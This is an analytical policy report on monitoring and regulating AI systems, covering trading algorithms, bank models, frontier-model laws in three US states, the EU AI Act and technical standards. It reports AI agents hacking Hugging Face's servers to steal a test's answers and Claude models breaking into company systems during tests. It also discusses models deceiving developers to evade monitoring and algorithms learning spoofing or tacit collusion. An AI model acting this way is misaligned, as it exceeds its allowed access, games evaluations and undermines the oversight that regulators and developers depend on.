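Each year the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and compliance, and correct any deficiencies. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a test of whether the firm's systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Knight's experience shows the weakness of self-assessment. Its chief executive had signed a yearly certificate months before the loss, but the reviewers had mostly checked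 that existing controls worked, without asking which were missing.

The regulation is much more specific than the EU AI Act's monitoring duty, since it states what firms must measure and how quickly an alert must appear. But it leaves the numerical limits to each firm. A single legal figure would work badly, because a price collar of 2% may suit a large company's shares but block normal trading in a small company's. However, this freedom lets a firm set its limits so high that they rarely stop anything.

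### Retraining and small recalibrations

After a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, national regulators and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) examined how firms used these limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) reports that most firms had built them into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing is not binding, but explains what ESMA expects under the same testing, monitoring and self-assessment rules.

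Because traders might override the limits, ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader but lets them continue. A trader cannot override a hard block alone, or avoid it by splitting a large order. Firms must have hard blocks, while ESMA only recommends soft ones.

ESMA also defines a material change, which triggers new tests, as any modification that "may alter" an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine learning component, replacing a data feed and using the algorithm in a new market. This definition is broader than the AI Act's "substantial modification" because it also covers changes the firm planned. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not currently cover trading algorithms.

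Frequent small changes are harder to deal with because, as ESMA warns, a series of recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Small updates to a medical device can add up in the same way. If an algorithm adjusts itself every night and its average order size grows by 1% each trading day, that size doubles in 70 trading days (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). ESMA does not say how much accumulated change should trigger a new test.

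ESMA wants national regulators to check how firms account for the use of AI in their algorithms when they do their yearly self-assessments. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it, and the contract should let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

### Why trading suits live control

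Real-time limits work in trading partly because the relevant quantities are easy to measure. A firm's computers can check the price and size of an order before sending it, and can add up the firm's positions, without assessing whether the trade is a good one. A hospital, by contrast, may have to wait for a diagnosis before it can tell whether a sepsis alert was right.

Exchanges also confirm trades almost immediately, so a firm can spot an abnormal position in time to stop it from growing.

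Finally, a firm can usually stop trading without hurting anyone, since most unsent orders are only missed opportunities for the firm. However, the kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, not completed trades, and Knight held unwanted positions worth several billion dollars after its router stopped. If many firms withdraw at once during a crash, other investors may also find no one to trade with. EU rules therefore require a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly conditions, and to plan how it will manage the remaining positions.

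These controls limit the size and speed of a failure, but an algorithm can manipulate a market while staying within every limit.

### Manipulation defined by its effects

Suppose a firm trains an algorithm to maximise profit. The algorithm learns by trial and error that when it places several large sell orders, other traders lower their prices because they expect the market to fall. It then buys at the lower price and cancels its sell orders. Traders call this spoofing. Nobody at the firm told the algorithm to deceive anyone, so a law that required proof of intent would be hard to apply.

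The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 avoids this difficulty. Under Article 12, manipulation includes orders or other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secure a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". Like the ban on AI-made sexual images, this civil rule can therefore apply to an outcome that the firm did not want. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Other parts of the definition deal with deception, and a separate EU directive requires criminal penalties for serious, intentional manipulation.

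Article 13 of the Commission's trading regulation also requires firms to run automated surveillance of all their orders and transactions for signs of manipulation. Alerts from this surveillance may arrive as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The longer deadline makes sense because spoofing is a pattern across several orders, and one cancelled order is usually innocent. Firms must check each year whether their surveillance raises too many false alarms or misses too much, and must report suspicious activity to the regulator.

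### Algorithms that learn to collude

Defining manipulation by its effects works less well if several algorithms learn to avoid competing with one another. Suppose two algorithms know that a share priced at €100 is really worth €112. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by €1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises to €108 and each earns €1,600 (400 × €4). If each buys only 300, the price rises to €106 and each earns €1,800 (300 × €6). Other investors lose because they sell at a price further from the true value.

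Each algorithm can increase its profit by buying more shares. If one buys 450 while the other buys 300, the first earns €2,025 (450 × 4.5). Human traders might agree to limit their purchases, but such an agreement would leave evidence and could break competition law.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether algorithms could reach this result on their own. It simulated a market with a few informed traders, others who trade for reasons unrelated to that information, and a market maker who sets the price. The informed traders were algorithms that learned by trial and error from their own profits. They could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. Over many rounds, they learned to trade less aggressively, earned more than they would have by competing, and made prices less informative.

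The study found two ways this could happen. When prices contained little random noise, the algorithms learned to respond to a suspicious price with a period of aggressive trading, which made cheating unprofitable. When prices contained a lot of noise, the algorithms could not recognise cheating, but one that had lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck tended to stop trying them. Since all the algorithms learned in the same way, they shared this bias and traded less aggressively.

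Article 12 probably does not cover such behaviour. Each algorithm buys a share that appears underpriced, so its orders do not send a false signal. A regulator could argue that the price of €106 is artificial, but would need to know that the price would have been €108 under competition. Competition law has a similar gap. The EU's ban on cartels requires an agreement or at least some coordination between companies, and companies are allowed to adapt independently to what their competitors do.

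Monitoring by individual firms would not help much either, because each firm sees only its own orders, which are smaller than expected and well within its limits. A regulator with both firms' records could look for the pattern. It could also copy the algorithms into a simulation, make one trade aggressively and see whether the other retaliates. This test would miss collusion that comes from a shared learning bias, which involves no retaliation.

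Real markets may not work like the simulation. They may have more competitors, which makes restraint much harder to sustain. In the example above, cheating raises profit by only 12.5% when two algorithms share the restrained total of 600 shares. If ten algorithms shared it, each would earn €360, but one that cheated could earn €1,089. Real markets also change constantly, whereas the simulated algorithms learned over a very large number of rounds under stable rules. Firms use different methods, and few would let an algorithm experiment at random with their own money for long.

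These objections make spontaneous collusion less likely in large, busy markets but are weaker for thinly traded securities with only a few active firms. Firms can train algorithms in simulations before using them, which removes much of the cost of experimenting. If several firms buy similar models from one supplier, their algorithms may share the same biases. The study gives regulators reason to look for collusion, but it is not evidence that collusion is already common.

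### How US banks review their models

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, detect fraud and estimate possible losses. Because borrowers may take years to default, a bank can make many more loans before it discovers that a credit model was wrong.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on bank models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance called for people independent of a model's developers and users to validate it. They were to check whether the model's theory, data and assumptions were sound, and to back-test it by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

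The 2011 guidance also called for ongoing monitoring. Banks were expected to check whether changes in their products, customers or markets made a model unsuitable, compare the model's results with those of other models, and analyse how often staff overrode it. They were also expected to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. The guidance was not legally binding, but examiners could criticise banks that did not follow it. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

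On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version still covers validation, monitoring and comparing model results with actual outcomes, but adapts them to each bank's size and risks. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without an underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this definition as narrower than the old one.

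Adapting reviews to risk is defensible, since a small bank with one simple credit model gains little from an elaborate yearly validation. The promise not to criticise banks for ignoring the guidance goes further. If a large bank decided not to monitor an important model, examiners could object only on the basis of another rule or the resulting risk to the bank.

Banks could also use live limits, as trading firms do. A bank can't immediately measure how accurate its credit model is, but it knows how much it has lent based on the model. It could cap lending under each new version until enough borrowers have had time to repay or default. A faulty update would then affect a limited number of loans, even if the bank took a year to discover the fault.

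### Generative AI and agents

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because, according to the agencies, both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* cites an OCC report that also describes practical difficulties, including a lack of explainability and validation methods that are still developing. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but it is less clear what it should compare a chatbot's advice with.

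These difficulties justify different tests, but they are a poor reason to leave the systems out. A model that changes quickly needs more monitoring than one that stays the same. The agencies could have applied the general principles, such as keeping a list of systems and testing material changes, while they worked on the details. Instead they said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC report covered by Law360 still describes the request as forthcoming.

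*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. An OCC (2026) framework for examiners covers what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. It includes risk tiers, testing, performance monitoring and additions to model risk management. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

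An agent that changes itself is especially hard to review, because examiners normally expect a particular version with an owner, a test result and an approval. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes letting an agent change its instructions, its use of tools and the way it combines tasks, but not its underlying model. Before release, a test must show that each change significantly reduces errors on past cases and turns no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones.

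Akhtyamov simulated a system that flags suspicious bank customers. Partway through, the rules on whom to flag became narrower, so the system raised too many alerts. Analysts reviewed every alert but only 5% of the customers the system cleared, so it received feedback on most of its false alarms but on few of the suspicious customers it missed. In 90 runs with the test, the system adopted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of those 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases.

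In comparison runs without the test, the system adopted any change that reduced the visible errors in recent cases. It made 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. In one scenario it missed an average of 79.7%, while its false alarm rate looked as good as a correctly updated system's. It had reduced false alarms by flagging fewer people, so a bank that monitored only the alerts would have seen an improvement.

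The simulation used invented data and simple programs in place of language models, and the correct repair was always among the options. It therefore shows that the test can select good changes, but not that a real agent would propose them. People also had to write the new rules as code to relabel the past cases. When Akhtyamov kept the old labels, the test rejected every proposed change. In the hardest scenario, the test blocked the correct repair in half the runs because its tolerance for new errors was too strict. It also would not protect a bank whose supplier changed the underlying model, because it checks only changes the agent proposes.

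## Frontier models: catastrophic harm and reports to the state

A bank that builds its software on another company's model can test how well the model detects fraud, but it has little reason to check whether the model could also help someone attack a power grid. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address such dangers by regulating the developers of frontier models, regardless of what their customers use the models for. The EU AI Act imposes similar duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

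### Why these laws regulate developers

A law on hiring tools can define the harm in advance because the tool's purpose is known, but a frontier model has no single purpose. A model that can find flaws in software can help a security team repair them or a criminal exploit them, and it has this ability before anyone chooses a use for it. The developer can test for the ability before release and change the model's training, which customers usually cannot do.

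An AI system can also cause harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A law that applied only to particular uses of AI would probably not have covered this attack, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

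California's legislature explained its reasons in Senate Bill 53, which the AGORA archive reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It was concerned about catastrophic risks from malicious use and malfunctions, but did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that these companies' models might become dangerous later and require another law.

### Who the state laws cover

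California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the main penalties apply only to large developers, so a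 smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking those penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
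| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts, or pay $1,000 for each day it fails to do so.

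The main penalties are small for large developers, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of their yearly revenue. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The main difference between the three laws is that Illinois requires an audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An early version of California's bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final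 law does not require them.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
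- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The laws exclude information that is already public in a similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The numbers are partly a political choice, since the early version of California's bill set the threshold at 100 deaths. The "single incident" requirement may matter more. If a model helped cause 20 separate accidents that each killed ten people, none would reach the threshold, despite 200 deaths in total. Sycophancy that slightly worsened the mental health of millions of users would not qualify either.

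The definition also treats hacking by a model differently from hacking by people who use one. If criminals supervise every step of an attack, the model has not acted "with no meaningful human oversight", so the risk of such an attack may fall outside the definition even if the expected damage exceeds $1 billion.

### What counts as a reportable incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the states again define in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with the model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

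A foreign government could therefore steal a frontier model's weights without the theft being reportable, as long as nobody was injured. In September 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. The change reduces trivial reports but also removes many warnings that might come before a disaster.

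At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the California Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Snow's answer fits the text of the law if nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive OpenAI itself. But one of the law's stated aims is to let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge.

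### Changed models and use inside the company

Under all three laws, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

None of the laws defines a substantial modification. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides what counts as one. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" this and other matters, while New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" them. New York's wording makes it harder to publish a vague policy, but still lets the company choose the test.

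The California and New York laws will rarely cover a company that modifies somebody else's model, because their definitions of a developer depend on how much computing power the company itself has used. Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning would normally fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

A developer does not need a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, because "deploy" means making the model available to others. But large developers must address internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The developer can set that other schedule itself in California but needs the state's agreement in New York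 and Illinois. The summaries are confidential. They are the states' best opportunity to learn about a dangerous model before its release, though the laws set no minimum standard for the assessments.

### The EU duties and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths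 or amount of damage for a risk to be systemic.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can comply. It is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show compliance in another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign.

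Under the safety chapter, providers define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. For hacking, a provider might define a lower tier as finding known flaws and a higher one as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. The provider then decides whether the risk at each tier is acceptable and what safeguards are needed. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk.

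The provider describes this reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After release, the provider must keep monitoring the model, using sources such as user feedback, reports of misuse and outside research. It must update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, a new tool or a discovery about what the existing model can do. For its most capable models, the provider generally has to update the report at least every six months.

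The Code's deadlines for initial incident reports run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. They resemble those for high-risk systems, such as ten days for a death, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Unlike the American states, the EU can therefore expect a report about stolen weights even if nobody was injured.

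A different rule determines when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modification must use more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶. If the company modifying a model with systemic risk cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The original provider's own updates normally count as part of the same model's life, so that provider's duties continue without this test.

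The one-third rule is easy to calculate and spares thousands of companies that only adapt a model to their own documents. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. In this example, a fine-tuning run of 10²² operations could remove a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks while using only one ten-thousandth of the computing power needed to make the company a provider. The guidelines treat the threshold as an indication, which leaves the Commission some room to change its approach.

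### An update that makes a model better at hacking

Suppose a large developer retrains its model in 2028, when all these duties apply. In a test, the version on sale breaks into 10% of the simulated company networks, and the new version breaks into 70%. Nobody has been harmed, but staff have begun to use the new version and the developer wants to release it next month.

None of the four regimes requires an incident report, because a new ability is not an incident. None automatically forbids the release either. The developer's other duties depend on where it operates:

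- **California.** The developer has to apply its framework. If 70% is above its own threshold for dangerous hacking ability, it must take the precautions it promised. If the update is a substantial modification by its own criteria, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. The next summary on internal use should cover any assessment of the new version.
- **New York.** The same duties apply, but the framework must describe the thresholds and precautions in more detail. The state also has to agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months.
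- **Illinois.** The duties are again similar, and at the next yearly audit an outsider will check whether the developer followed its framework. That may be months after the release.
- **EU.** A developer that follows the Code has to complete its risk assessment and update the Model Report before it makes the new version available. It must not go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable. The AI Office can ask for information, test the model and require safeguards.

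The EU regime is the strictest here because the developer has to justify the release to a regulator that can challenge its reasoning. Under the state laws, a developer could release a model after an alarming test result and still comply, if its own framework allowed the release and it published an accurate summary of the result.

The results under the state laws and the Code would differ more if nobody had updated the model. Suppose users raised the old version's success rate from 10% to 70% by combining several copies of it. The state laws would not require a new transparency report, because the developer would not have released anything new. The Code could require an updated report if the discovery undermined the developer's earlier reasoning.

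If the new version then escaped from a test, broke into another company's network and caused $5 million in damage, the state laws would still probably not require a report unless the model had deceived its developer. The Code's five-day reporting deadline could apply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order safeguards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

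The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came just before this date. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the next day officials said the Commission was in talks with both developers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese news site Yicai.

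The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

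By October the Commission was investigating both companies, but it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that the rules don't cover an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that the duty to manage a model's risks begins during development, as it does under the Code. If the developer's argument succeeds, the EU will have strong powers over released models but much weaker ones over the versions that laboratories use before release.

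These steps put pressure on the companies but do not order them to change a model. The Commission describes informal technical discussions as its "first tool of choice" (European Commission). It also has limited capacity to test models itself. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

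### Rare harms and self-made thresholds

A hospital can count missed sepsis cases, but nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to estimate how often they happen. Suppose an update doubles the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The chance of seeing none in ten years falls only from 90% (0.99¹⁰) to 82% (0.98¹⁰), so ten years without a catastrophe would be very little evidence of which risk the public had faced.

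Regulators have to rely on evidence that comes before catastrophic harm, such as dangerous abilities, attempted misuse, stolen weights and escapes from tests. The EU Code covers more of this evidence than the state laws do. Shared reporting of near misses would help because each developer sees only a few. Tests provide more data, but they are weaker evidence when a model can tell it is being tested.

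Developers that choose their own thresholds are also difficult to compare. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards once its model can break into 50% of the simulated networks, and another sets the threshold at 90%. A model that breaks into 70% would require extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both companies would comply with the state laws. The second could have started with a threshold of 60% and raised it before the release, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

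This freedom is reasonable because researchers do not agree on which test score makes a model dangerous, and a number written into a statute could be out of date within months. But lawmakers could require every developer to run some of the same tests and publish the results, without fixing a limit. Outsiders could then see that one company accepts a risk that another does not.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their promises. The state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits address part of this objection, but an auditor who checks compliance with a framework could give a good report to a company whose framework is too permissive.

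### The case for state laws and the threat of pre-emption

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state House, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reports. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents California's approach as a way to collect evidence for future rules without halting the technology's development. That argument is strongest if the state receives evidence about near misses, which California's definition of an incident mostly excludes.

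Critics of New York's original bill warned that it could slow innovation and divide national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The second objection is weaker now that New York has rewritten its law to match California's more closely and Illinois has copied much of both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models across the country. Developers still face three regulators and two reporting deadlines, but they can meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours.

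The federal government could replace or weaken these laws. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order to oppose state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Congress's power to override them is much clearer, and under its own terms California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

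In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require large frontier developers to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees (DLA Piper, 2026). This could be stricter than the Illinois law, which does not license auditors, but a federal system would take time to set up, and pre-emption could stop the Illinois audits before federal ones were ready.

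Congress had not enacted such a law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard and toughen oversight.

The three states have prepared for federal rules that would leave state law in force. California and New York can let developers report incidents through an equivalent federal system instead, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

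## Technical standards and designs for a common monitoring rule

Many laws require companies to monitor their AI systems or keep them accurate, without specifying what to measure. Technical standards can fill part of this gap. They contain definitions, requirements and test methods that experts have agreed on, and they are usually voluntary. Governments can also write measurements into their own rules, or require companies to choose and justify their own.

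### From a legal duty to a measurement

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to decide who is eligible for housing benefit, and the vendor retrains it every month. The EU AI Act treats such a system as high-risk and requires it to have an appropriate level of accuracy. To check whether it does, someone must first decide which errors to count, who determines the correct answer, how many claims to examine and how many errors are too many.

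Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard can settle only some of these questions. It can describe how to test a system and what evidence to keep, but it can't set an error limit that makes sense in every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They therefore propose adding sector profiles, which set measures and limits for a particular use. For the benefits model, the layers could look like this:

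- **Law:** the system must be appropriately accurate.
- **General standard:** the provider must report error rates with their statistical uncertainty.
- **Sector profile:** the model must not wrongly refuse more than 15% of the eligible people in any listed group.
- **Provider's test plan:** the vendor tests each new version on 600 eligible claims from each group.

Some AI systems give different outputs when someone repeats a test. Bisconti and Galisai would accept this as long as the measured properties stay stable. For example, a chatbot could word its advice differently each time if its error rate stayed within a stated range.

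### The European standards

The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that support EU laws. A joint committee drafts the text, and national members comment on it and normally vote. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity. These providers do not have to defend their own method point by point, though a regulator can still find that they broke the law. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which are listed in its annex.

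EN 18286, on quality management, is so far the only harmonised standard for high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes clauses on changes to systems, monitoring after release and serious incidents. For requirements such as accuracy, the draft lets providers use other standards or their own technical solutions.

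The risk management standard is still a draft, which the standards bodies sent out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two vendors of benefits software could both follow the standard even if one accepted a wrongful refusal rate of 5% and the other accepted 20%.

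The draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also went out for comment in May. It requires logs that help identify possible substantial modifications and let a regulator verify that the system was working as the version its provider released. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. This would help when harm appears after the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. CEN lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Act's rules for recruitment tools and benefits software apply. The draft relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was also unfinished in June (Adam Leon Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

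The joint committee had 35 standards and related documents in development in July, including drafts on bias and data quality, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government. Providers can also use regulators' guidance. The *Post-market monitoring guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains how to write a monitoring plan and lists possible indicators in its annexes, including some on users' actions and security.

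### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. The certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing its AI, with policies, responsibilities and reviews, but not that a particular model is accurate or complies with the EU AI Act. For example, a vendor could hold a valid certificate while its model for assessing benefit claims wrongly rejected one in five eligible people.

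The British standards body BSI (2026), which also sells certification, compares ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's processes and lets the organisation choose among controls, whereas Article 17 calls for design checks and tests for each AI system. Evaluation under the standard covers the organisation's performance, while the EU monitoring duty covers the system's performance after release.

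The certificate can still be useful to a buyer, because a vendor without clear responsibilities is unlikely to monitor its products well. But a welfare agency would also need test results for the version it plans to use. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

### What experts told the US standards agency

In April and May 2025, the US standards agency, NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. NIST staff also reviewed 87 papers. They began with 23, then followed citations and suggestions from the workshops. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by type of monitoring and type of problem. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, which distinguishes six categories of monitoring:

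| Category | What it checks | Possible check for the benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How many eligible people it refuses |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | How many claims a database failure delays |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often caseworkers overrule it |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Whether forged documents deceive it |
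| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards | Whether refusal letters give the required reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | How many refused claimants lose their homes |

Workshop participants focused more on human factors and less on security than the papers did. They reported a lack of trusted standards, missing baselines and poor ground truth, and said it was often unclear what to monitor. One participant said that even when a monitor detects an anomaly, the plan for responding may be unclear.

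Some of the obstacles are commercial. Monitoring is expensive, customers may not pay extra for it, and companies have little reason to disclose incidents that make them look bad. Competition also encourages them to release products quickly.

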